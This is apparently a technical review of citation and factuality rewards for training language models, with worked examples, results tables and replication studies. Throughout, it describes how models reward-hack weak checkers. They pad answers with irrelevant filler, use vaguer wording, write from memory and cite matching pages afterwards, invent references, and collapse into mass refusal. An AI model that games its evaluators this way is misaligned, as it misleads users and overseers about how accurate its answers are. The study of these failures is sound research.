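CaRR encourages agents to search more, since each statement needs evidence, but more searching doesn't always lead to better citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that factual support for research agents' citations fell by about 42 per cent as the number of tool calls (single actions such as running a search or opening a page) rose from 2 to 150. An agent that has read dozens of pages on the same subject may have more trouble matching facts to pages, although the fall alone doesn't establish the cause.

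DR Tulu averaged only 4.3 tool calls per scientific question, so its citation scores are a poor guide to how well an agent would cite after 150 calls. Developers who want reliable citations from long searches would need to include such searches in both training and testing, which means each answer would take longer and the judge would have more text to read.

### What a supporting citation can't show

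A citation can support the text even if its source is unreliable. In the lighthouse example, the page with the wrong height earns as much credit as an official survey would. Shao and colleagues told the model that wrote many of their training examples to prefer peer-reviewed papers and other authoritative sources, but their citation reward has no term for how authoritative a source is.

In a separate test on genetic variants, a judge did check whether an answer cited the type of evidence that the question asked for, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells. When assessing support, the judge was instructed to accept a source for which only the title was available if the title suggested that the paper was probably relevant. Some of the citations that passed may therefore have been on the right subject without backing the claim.

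Another approach is to reward a model for choosing the source that an expert chose. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, removed a citation from each, and trained a small Qwen3 model to search for the missing paper. The reward was 1 if the model chose the paper the author had cited, and 0 otherwise. Training on only 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4 to 59.8 per cent on 299 passages from later papers.

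This reward draws on an author's knowledge of the field, which a judge that reads only a claim and a snippet doesn't have. But authors also cite a paper because it is famous or convenient, and the reward gives no credit for a different paper that supports the passage equally well. It also doesn't check whether the chosen paper supports the passage, which Choi and colleagues treat as a separate step.

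A citation can also be correct without being *faithful*. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source to write it. If a model learned during pretraining that the lighthouse dates from 1871, writes the date from memory, and then attaches a page that happens to give the same year, the citation is correct but not faithful. Choi and colleagues also describe their work as a step towards "faithful attribution", but they mean finding the source that the author intended.

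A reader who wants to check one date can use an unfaithful citation as well as a faithful one. Unfaithful citations become a problem when the reader takes them as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, because the model can generate a conclusion first, then search for pages that agree with it and leave out the rest.

Neither DR Tulu's reward nor CaRR can detect whether an agent wrote a claim from memory and then cited a page that supports it, because both compare finished text with the retrieved material. They do require the agent to have retrieved the page, but it can do that and still write from memory. One test would be to change a date in the retrieved page, say from 1871 to 1881, and have the agent answer again. If it still writes 1871 and cites the altered page, it probably didn't rely on the page for the date. If it writes 1881, the page influenced the answer. Running this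 test during training would require at least one extra answer for each source tested.

An answer that cites reliable sources can still mislead if it leaves others out. Suppose the agent retrieves one page that gives a lighthouse's height as 31 metres and two that give 27. It writes "31 metres" and cites the first page. The citation reward gives full credit because the judge sees only the cited snippet. CaRR would also accept the claim if it were one of the statements needed for the answer. The GopherCite paper raises the same concern about quotations, and Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the risks of systems like theirs.

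A reward could check for this by also giving the judge the uncited snippets. DR Tulu may already have a way to check, because the model that writes new rubric criteria during training receives the search results along with the answers. That model could add a criterion that the answer must mention the disagreement about the height. This would work only if the agent had retrieved the conflicting pages and the model detected the conflict. An agent that searched for "Farrow Point lighthouse 31 metres" might never find the other two pages, and then neither the judge nor the model writing the rubric would have evidence that the sources disagree.

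## How a model can score well without becoming more accurate

A checker that agrees with people before training can still be a poor reward, because training changes the answers. How well it works as a reward depends on whether the policy can influence when the checker makes mistakes.

### Random errors and errors that depend on wording

Suppose the checker's mistakes are random. Every unsupported claim then has the same chance of passing, whatever its wording or subject, and every supported claim has the same chance of failing. If an accepted claim earns 1 and a rejected claim earns 0, a supported claim earns 1 − FNR on average and an unsupported one earns FPR. The gap between them is

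$$(1-\mathrm{FNR}) - \mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}.$$

If a checker wrongly rejects 20 per cent of supported claims and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of unsupported ones, the gap between their average scores shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Supported claims still earn more, but single comparisons between answers become less reliable. For example, if two answers have 45 claims each, with 50 per cent supported in one and 60 per cent in the other, the worse answer scores higher about a quarter of the time. Training makes thousands of such comparisons, so better answers still score higher overall.

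*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same result for GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. The policy improves if the gap is positive, learns nothing if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. By this standard, even mediocre judges are good enough. The error counts from Leung and colleagues give a gap of 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections for a verifier's errors, but they require estimates of its error rates.

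Real checkers make more mistakes on some kinds of claims than on others, and the policy controls which kinds it writes. Suppose a checker accepts 10 per cent of specific unsupported claims, such as "It closed in 1988", and 60 per cent of loosely worded ones, such as "It guided ships for generations". Suppose also that the checker never rejects a supported claim, and that the policy's share of unsupported claims stays at half.

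| Stage of training | Loose wording among unsupported claims | False positive rate | Claims actually supported | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 12.5% | 50% | 56% |
| Midway | 50% | 35% | 50% | 68% |
| Late | 100% | 60% | 50% | 80% |

A test before training would have found a false positive rate of 12.5 per cent, which was correct for the answers the policy wrote at that time. Measured precision then rises by 24 points, although no claim becomes better supported. The policy would earn more reward by replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one, but that requires correct information about the subject, while changing the wording does not.

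*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the answer, and noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how to detect this by scoring the policy's answers during training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge were always too generous by the same amount, its scores would be higher but would still rise and fall with the stronger judge's. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge's bias. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so developers also need some human verdicts.

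### Short answers

An answer with one correct claim has the same precision as an answer with fifty correct claims, but as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out, it is much easier to write. A binary reward strengthens the incentive to make fewer claims because a single error fails the whole answer. If each claim has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing an error, an answer with $n$ claims passes with probability $0.9^n$. Cutting an answer from 20 claims to five therefore raises its chance of passing from 12 to 59 per cent. The remaining claims are no more accurate, and the reader loses 13.5 correct ones on average.

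The usual reply is that the KL penalty and the starting policy limit this effect. Suppose the starting policy writes 20-claim answers 95 per cent of the time and five-claim answers the rest of the time. In the exact solution to the training objective, a binary reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Even if the trained policy wrote only passing answers, about 80 per cent of them would still be long, because the starting policy rarely wrote short ones.

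That calculation assumes the policy can tell which of its long answers will pass. On a new question it may only be able to choose between a long answer, with an average reward of 0.12, and a short one, with an average of 0.59. The same formula predicts that most answers will be short unless $\beta$ is above about 0.16. Chen, Asai and colleagues used much lower values. In their ablation, a $\beta$ of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. For their main results they used 0.003 with Qwen3-4B and 0.001 with Qwen3-8B, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

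Since even 0.003 is far below 0.16, something else must have kept the answers from shrinking. One reason is that real training stops long before it reaches the exact solution. The policy may also be able to distinguish risky claims from safe ones to some extent. Suppose 15 of the 20 claims each have a 1 per cent chance of error and the other five each have a 37 per cent chance, which still averages 10 per cent. The full answer passes 9 per cent of the time. Without the five risky claims it passes 86 per cent of the time, and cutting ten of the safe claims as well adds only nine points. A policy that can identify its risky claims can therefore get most of the gain by dropping only those. This would explain why the biographies in that experiment lost many unsupported claims but hardly any correct ones.

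### Filler claims

A policy can also raise its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to pass. For example, the answer about Leon Wildes that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported was mostly about immigration law. It admitted that details about him were not readily available, but this carried no penalty because the admission gave the checker little to test. The legal facts were easy to confirm, and the checker had no step for deciding whether they answered the question. At the extreme, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score very highly on both precision and detail.

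The researchers measured the problem by training the same model with different parts of their reward. In the table, $\lambda$ is the weight on detail, and the relevance term has a weight of 0.1 wherever it appears. The figures are averages over six question sets, and the win rate is measured against the starting model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
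| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* notes that the 1 in the denominator of $F/(T+1)$ favours answers with more claims, which may be one reason. But the win rate fell to 43.5 per cent, which suggests that some of the facts were irrelevant.

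Adding the detail term lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent but raised precision, even though a model normally makes more mistakes when it goes into more detail. The average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95 per cent of the net addition was supported, compared with 75 per cent of the claims in the precision-only answers. The researchers examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

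The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With the relevance term in place, adding the detail term at $\lambda = 0.01$ produced 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the answers became much longer and the win rate dropped below 50 per cent again.

The detail term may not explain the whole fall from 43.5 to 36.9 per cent. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Part of the difference could be chance variation between two training runs.

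It is also unclear why a relevance term worth only 0.1 was enough to prevent padding. Suppose an answer has ten claims, six of them supported. Its precision term is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding ten supported filler claims raises it to 16/21, or 0.76. Even if the filler turns a win on relevance into a loss, the padded answer still scores more than 0.1 higher.

However, most answers in the experiment had far more than ten claims, and each filler claim raises the precision term less in a long answer. The next table shows how much filler raises it for several kinds of answers.

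| Answer | Supported / extracted | 1 filler claim | 3 filler claims | 10 filler claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer from the example | 6 / 10 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Average answer before training | 23.5 / 45.6 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Hard Factory question before training | 7.8 / about 35 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Accurate answer | 18 / 20 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Adding ten filler claims to an average answer raises its reward by slightly less than losing the relevance comparison lowers it. GRPO also compares only the answers that the policy samples, four per question in this experiment, and these probably seldom differ by ten filler claims. Even for the short answer, three filler claims add just under 0.1. If that much filler makes an answer lose the relevance comparison, training pushes the policy away from filler before its answers become heavily padded.

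This protection depends on how sensitive the relevance judge is. If one filler claim lowers the chance of winning by ten percentage points, it reduces the reward by 0.01 on average. That roughly cancels the gain from the claim for an average answer, but not for the short answer. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest when the policy has little information about the subject, as with Leon Wildes.

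The results partly fit this pattern. The win rate was lowest of the six sets on the hard Factory questions, where the number of supported claims rose most. The incentive was nearly as strong for biographies, but there the trained model won most comparisons. But a good win rate doesn't rule out filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a reproduction in which 36 per cent of the biographies from a model trained with this reward contained supported claims irrelevant to the question.

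The KL penalty probably does little to prevent this kind of padding. Chatbots often admit that they lack details and offer related information, so the starting policy already gives such answers a fair probability. The starting policy is much less likely to recite one Wikipedia article in reply to every question, so the penalty would make that harder to learn.

Giving the relevance judge more weight would create a different problem. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using only a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

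### Repetition, vague claims and copied text

Repeating a supported claim in different words has the same effect as filler if the splitter doesn't detect the repetition. Four restatements would raise the short answer's precision term from 0.55 to 0.67. Jiang and colleagues showed that repetitive biographies can outscore normal ones, but they had fine-tuned a model to write that way, so their result doesn't show how often a policy would learn to do this in training.

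A policy can also make its existing claims vaguer. "The lighthouse is tall" is easier to support than "The lighthouse is 31 metres high", because almost any description of the building would support it. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this in a model they trained with VeriScore as the reward. That model tended to write general, superficial descriptions, whereas the model trained with the binary reward gave structured, detailed answers.

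Vague claims are sometimes the right choice, because "tall" is better than a wrong number when the policy can't produce the correct height. The reader loses something only when the policy could have given the correct figure but left it out, and precision is the same in both cases. A better fact-checker would still mark the vague claims correct, because they are true. Developers would also have to measure whether the answer contains the information the user asked for.

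A pass-or-fail score alone does not solve these problems. When the researchers made VeriScore a binary reward by passing answers that scored at least 0.5, the reward remained sensitive to style and answer quality fell. In another test, they kept the check of the whole answer but replaced the binary verdict with a factuality rating from 0 to 10. The policy then exploited the fact that the verifier rated certain styles higher. They conclude that their reward works because it combines a binary verdict with a check of the whole answer.

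A policy that can search can also score well by copying a sentence from a retrieved page and citing the page. The sentence may not address the question, like the statements about biological evolution that Bing Chat copied. DR Tulu's citation reward would still give it full marks, and only the rubric could penalize it.

### Claims that no document mentions

A reward that penalises only contradictions would not penalise the lighthouse keeper's invented dog, because no document contradicts it. Whether adding the dog raises the score depends on the formula. If the reward is the share of claims that no document contradicts, and three of an answer's four claims meet that test, adding the dog raises the score from 3/4 to 4/5. Under a binary reward for the whole answer, adding the dog doesn't change the score.

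Chen, Asai and colleagues tried the first kind of reward, using VeriScore's claims. The policy exploited it by adding correct but less relevant statements, and the quality of its answers fell. The policy trained with their binary reward made far fewer unsupported claims in its biographies than before, so it was not filling its answers with invented details either. This is weaker evidence for obscure subjects, where a checker is least likely to find a contradiction, because the researchers had documents for every training question and every person in the biography test.

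### Weak judges in rubric training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a judge's errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GRPO and a rubric for each question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

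Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

A rising share of errors among new acceptances doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the judge. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, few new acceptances are genuine, so even random errors would make up more of them. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also got worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the scores from its training judge kept rising. Random errors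 at these rates should slow learning rather than reverse it. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why each wrongly accepted criterion had passed, and grouped the descriptions into three types:

- The answer met only part of the criterion (36.0 per cent).
- The judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it (34.6 per cent).
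- The answer was about the right topic but didn't make the required point (29.4 per cent).

Judges make similar kinds of mistakes when they check claims against passages. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar for both and barely changed during training. Developers could therefore study a judge's mistakes before training to learn which kinds of errors a policy is likely to exploit, even though the error rates may change.

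Even with a strong judge, training in medicine improved performance on the rubric but not factual correctness. When panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored higher for completeness (+1.07) but lower for factual correctness (−0.85) and relevance (−1.10), and much lower for conciseness (−2.91).

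The rubrics probably explain part of this. About 90 per cent of their weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9 per cent was on errors or other things it should avoid. The policy wrote longer answers that met more of the criteria and also made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weighting and the false claims as a correlation, because they did not train with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran training only once per setting, and nearly all the judgements came from language models.

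The experiment is most relevant to rewards that rely heavily on rubrics, such as those for deep research agents. A rubric that lists facts to include may not penalise false statements about anything else, whereas factual precision does.

### Invented references

An invented reference is an extreme case of a claim that no document mentions. It looks as good as a real one to a reader who doesn't look it up, so a reward that counts citations without checking them could teach a model to invent references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in already released models. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing its predictions and planned analysis before any model answered a question.

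The 900 questions covered US case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine reference to find. Naboulsi put them to 12 open models from three families. Each family included the base model, which had only been through initial training on large amounts of text, and versions saved after each of three later stages, together called *post-training*. The models answered from memory. Naboulsi then checked whether the references existed, first using academic and legal databases and then a language model with web access.

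The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference.

| Models | Plain question | Question that asks for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised the rate of invented references by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Longer answers don't explain the increase, because the rate in post-trained models was 28 points lower when Naboulsi asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations. Including three more models reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of them was a base model that also invented more references when asked for citations, so not all base models behave alike. The low rate in base models doesn't show that they are careful, since the three original ones cited something in only 5 to 21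 per cent of their answers.

The study's main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected that if rewards had taught models to invent references, the rate of invented references would rise most steeply for real but obscure works. Across the 12 models, the rise was not significantly steeper for these works than for well-known ones, but the test had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models, the chance was 83 per cent, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep for obscure works.

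Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first post-training stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage doesn't use a reward, which is evidence that optimising one wasn't the main cause. But the examples could still have passed on habits from other models trained with rewards.

Naboulsi also tested what a carelessly designed reward would favour. A simple scoring model, given only surface features of the citations such as their number and format, scored the post-trained answer higher in 86 per cent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent, close to chance, so the model was rewarding the number of citations. Zhu and colleagues' format score also rewards having more citations, but it checks their identifiers to guard against invented references.

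The exact rates are uncertain. In a test on references that Naboulsi alone had labelled, the automatic process missed about 22 per cent of the invented ones, and about 20 per cent of those it called invented were real. The language model also became more likely to call a reference invented partway through the study, though tests found no clear sign that this affected the main comparisons.

Naboulsi concludes that invented references may be a form of reward hacking, but that the study doesn't prove it. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply two citations without being able to look anything up will invent some, whatever reward its developers used. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the reward, for example by training two copies of the same model and rewarding one for the number of references it gives and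 the other only for references that exist.

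## Whether the reported gains hold up when others repeat the training

The people who designed these methods measured most of the gains described so far, usually after a single training run. In October 2026, a team from the company Factiverse and three European universities published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which they describe as the first independent reproduction of five such methods. It covers FLAME, FactAlign and the three-part reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, along with two methods that train on short questions with known answers, KnowRL and FAITH.

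KnowRL first trains the policy to imitate example answers, then trains it with GRPO. The policy receives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer, with smaller terms for format and for supported facts in its reasoning. With probability $p$ of being right, an attempt receives $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, so declining gives a higher average reward whenever $p$ is below 2/3.

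FAITH samples several answers to each training question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. It adds that estimate to the prompt, trains the policy with PPO, and then uses retrieved documents to correct the policy's answers.

### The original set-ups

The team first tried to repeat each method as its designers had described it. The table compares the main results.

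| Method and measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision, ordinary DPO → FLAME | 42.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% → 54.2% |
| FLAME: win rate against the ordinary DPO model | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in $F_1@100$ | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on SimpleQA, refusals excluded | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| Three-part reward: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
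| Three-part reward: supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH without its final stage: average gain in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

The replication team did not fully reproduce any method's results. The team counts FLAME's factuality result as reproduced because the retrained model scored above the published figure. But all four models the team retrained for this test scored higher than their published counterparts, so the gain from factuality training is more informative, and it was less than half the published size. FLAME's claim that factuality training does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up, possibly in part because the team had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and use a newer judge.

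FactAlign's released model beat the model it started from, but the team's retrained version got worse. The team used a smaller base model, gemma-2b, and left out the general preference data in the original recipe. They attribute the failure to the missing preference data.

KnowRL's accuracy gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, was reproduced, but it is a poor measure of the model's factual knowledge because the published score counts only the questions a model attempts. The released model declined 93 per cent of the team's 500 questions, compared with 10 per cent for the model it was trained from. It got two right out of about 35 attempts, while the original model got nine right out of about 449.

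KnowRL's own training could also collapse into refusal. In four of the team's runs, the policy ended up refusing at least 97 per cent of questions. These runs either skipped the imitation stage or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's rate. With the imitation stage and the lower rate, refusals stayed near 0.2 per cent. Refusing would still have earned a higher reward on most hard questions, but the policy almost never sampled a refusal, so training had little to reinforce.

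The team wrote to all five groups of authors about differences between their papers and their released code. Only FAITH's authors had replied by publication. They supplied training data for the final stage, too late for the team's runs, and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. The team also listed the zero weight on detail in the code for the three-part reward, but this difference is harmless because the main model in the July 2026 version of the paper by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also sets that weight to zero.

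### All five methods on one model

The five papers used different base models, questions and checkers, so the team trained every method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the answers with VeriScore and had a language model remove claims that didn't address the question. The table gives the results on 490 biographies.

| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter | $F_1@20$ after relevance filter |
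|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers are extremely short. Its average biography is three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The shortening began when the policy learned to imitate short reference answers, before it had received any reward.

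The only other significant gain came from the three-part reward, which raised filtered $F_1$ by 0.017 over the untrained model. This gain depends on $K$, which the team set to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier group of models. When they added the latest run to the group, the median rose to 23, and with $K = 23$ the gain was no longer significant.

The reward may not have produced the gain either. Before filtering, $F_1$ was 0.370 for the untrained model, 0.394 after the imitation stage, and 0.383 after reinforcement learning. On 248 everyday fact-seeking instructions, no method scored significantly higher than the untrained model.

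Results on short questions changed more, mostly for the worse. The untrained model declined to answer 81 per cent of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and got about 15 per cent wrong. The model trained with the three-part reward declined 41 per cent and got about 53 per cent wrong, while its correct answers rose from 3.4 to 5.2 per cent. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6 to 23.1 per cent. But the imitation stage alone had already produced nearly the same scores, so these changes can't be attributed to the reward.

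### Did training add irrelevant facts?

The team presents training with the three-part reward as a case of reward hacking, because 36 per cent of the trained model's biographies contained filler claims. In a run without the relevance term, the model was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It answered that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do, and this scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

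These examples show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training increased it. Among the methods that wrote full answers, between 178 and 223 of each method's 490 biographies (36 to 46 per cent) contained filler, with the three-part reward at the bottom of that range. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each biography by the model trained with that reward, and 1.4 from each by the untrained model. On the everyday instructions, the figures were 4.4 and 4.0. Llama already wrote filler before this training, which was probably too short to show whether the reward would increase it.

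The team also scored each model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting some of the rewards for length. FLAME's reward gave a higher score to the untrained model than to FLAME's own model. Only FactAlign's reward and the three-part reward clearly favoured the models trained on them, and the three-part reward did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check. The team concludes that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. However, several of the models may have barely learned to raise their own reward, in which case the experiment gives little evidence about the effects of training on these rewards.

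### How much the score depends on the checker

Changing the checker often affected the scores more than changing the training method did. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half. Excluding FAITH, relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the everyday instructions.

The source of evidence made a larger difference. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent. The model trained with the three-part reward scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against web search, but significantly above it when checked against Wikipedia, so a developer who used Wikipedia could have reported a success.

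To check how reliable VeriScore's verdicts were, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They worked independently, without seeing the verdicts, and judged each claim only from the search results they were given. They counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. Both thought 24 of the 300 were not claims.

| Comparison on web support | Same verdict | Kappa |
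|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and annotator 1 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and annotator 2 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' shared verdict | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with individual annotators about as well as another person would. It seems to do better than that in the last row, but that row leaves out every claim on which the annotators differed, and those were probably the hardest.

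On the claims where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of those it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. The untrained model's average biography had 12.0 accepted claims and 15.6 rejected ones. If the same rates applied there, about 17 of the 27.6 claims would have had support, or 62 per cent rather than the measured 43 per cent. VeriScore would have accepted about 3 per cent of the unsupported claims and rejected about 32 per cent of the supported ones. This estimate is rough because the audit mixed six models and two kinds of question, and deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

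A benchmark with these errors gives scores that are too low, but it can still rank two models correctly if it rejects good claims equally often for both. Used as a reward, it would give a policy little credit for inventing facts at random, but would also penalise many claims that the search results support.

A policy could also learn to phrase supported claims so that VeriScore counts them as supported. On these figures, the change in phrasing alone could raise measured precision by up to 19 points without making any claim better supported. There is no evidence that this explains the published 21-point gain on biographies.

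The relevance filter had a similar weakness. It was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, so it probably overestimated how much of each answer was irrelevant.

### What the small training budget leaves open

The reproduction is weak evidence against the three-part reward. The team trained for 400 steps, about 11 per cent of the original run by their count. They also trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the whole model. In the first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, far less than it varied from one batch to the next. The team had predicted a much smaller gain than the published one, and they say the result shows what about a tenth of the original training budget can achieve, not whether the method works.

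In the comparison on one model, every method also used a small adapter and had only one run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. FLAME was at a particular disadvantage because the team reused imitation data written by people and by Llama-2 70B, a different model, even though FLAME's designers had found that a model should learn from its own answers. KnowRL and FAITH were trained on short questions but tested on long answers too, though the team argues that FAITH's paper presents it as a general method.

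The finding that on-policy and offline training perform alike also calls for caution, because neither changed the model much here. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found almost the same precision with DPO and GRPO after full training. But in experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, on-policy training with VeriScore cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on long answers by 21.3 points, while DPO cut it by 8.5.

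### Other teams' runs of the same rewards

Two other papers use these rewards as baselines for a new method. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared VeriScore with their binary reward. *Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026, trained five models with each reward and compared them with its own method. The table shows the precision each team measured on biographies.

| Tested by | Model | Reward | Before → after |
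|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Three-part | 25.9% → 47.1% |
| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | Llama-3.1-8B | Three-part | 35.1% → 34.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.1-8B | Three-part | 41.4% → 44.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.1-8B | Binary | 41.4% → 44.3% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 23.8% → 48.3% |
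| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Binary | 23.8% → 54.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | Three-part | 30.7% → 29.7% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | Binary | 30.7% → 29.6% |

The VeriScore result from Chen, Asai and colleagues is the best evidence that the gains extend beyond the team that first reported them. They had no reason to favor a competing reward, yet training with it doubled precision on biographies. Their VeriScore run covered 128,000 answers in 1,000 steps, while the reproduction covered about 1,600 answers in 400 steps, assuming one question per step. They stopped the VeriScore run early because the model was losing other skills. Their runs with the binary reward typically lasted 2,000 steps, so the two rewards did not get equal training.

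*Only Say What You Know* reports almost no gain in precision for the same Qwen3-8B model with either reward. The paper gives the formulas for these runs but not their length, so short training could be the reason. The rewards were also baselines for the researchers' own method, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully. Their checker used GPT-5, and its scores are on a very different scale from those in the original paper. On the hard Factory questions, it gave Llama-3.1-8B a precision of 58.9 per cent before either reward was applied, compared with 22.2 per cent in the original. The researchers had first taught the Llama models to reason, which may explain some of the difference.

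In *Only Say What You Know*, both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score, from an average $F_1$ of 61.5 to about 68. Nearly all of this gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7 to about 81 per cent, while precision stayed near 63 per cent. The answers contained more supported claims, but the share of claims that were unsupported barely changed. In the original experiment, precision rose too.

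The researchers' own method, *calibration-aware generation*, doesn't use a reward in its main stage. VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model then learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. When answering a new question, it labels its own reasoning steps and leaves the unreliable ones out of its final answer.

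This raised average precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points across the five models, more than either reward did in the same tests. Recall fell for the three Qwen3 models, and their final answers were 56 to 63 per cent shorter in the efficiency test. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so a model that learned to omit claims VeriScore tends to reject would look more accurate than it was.

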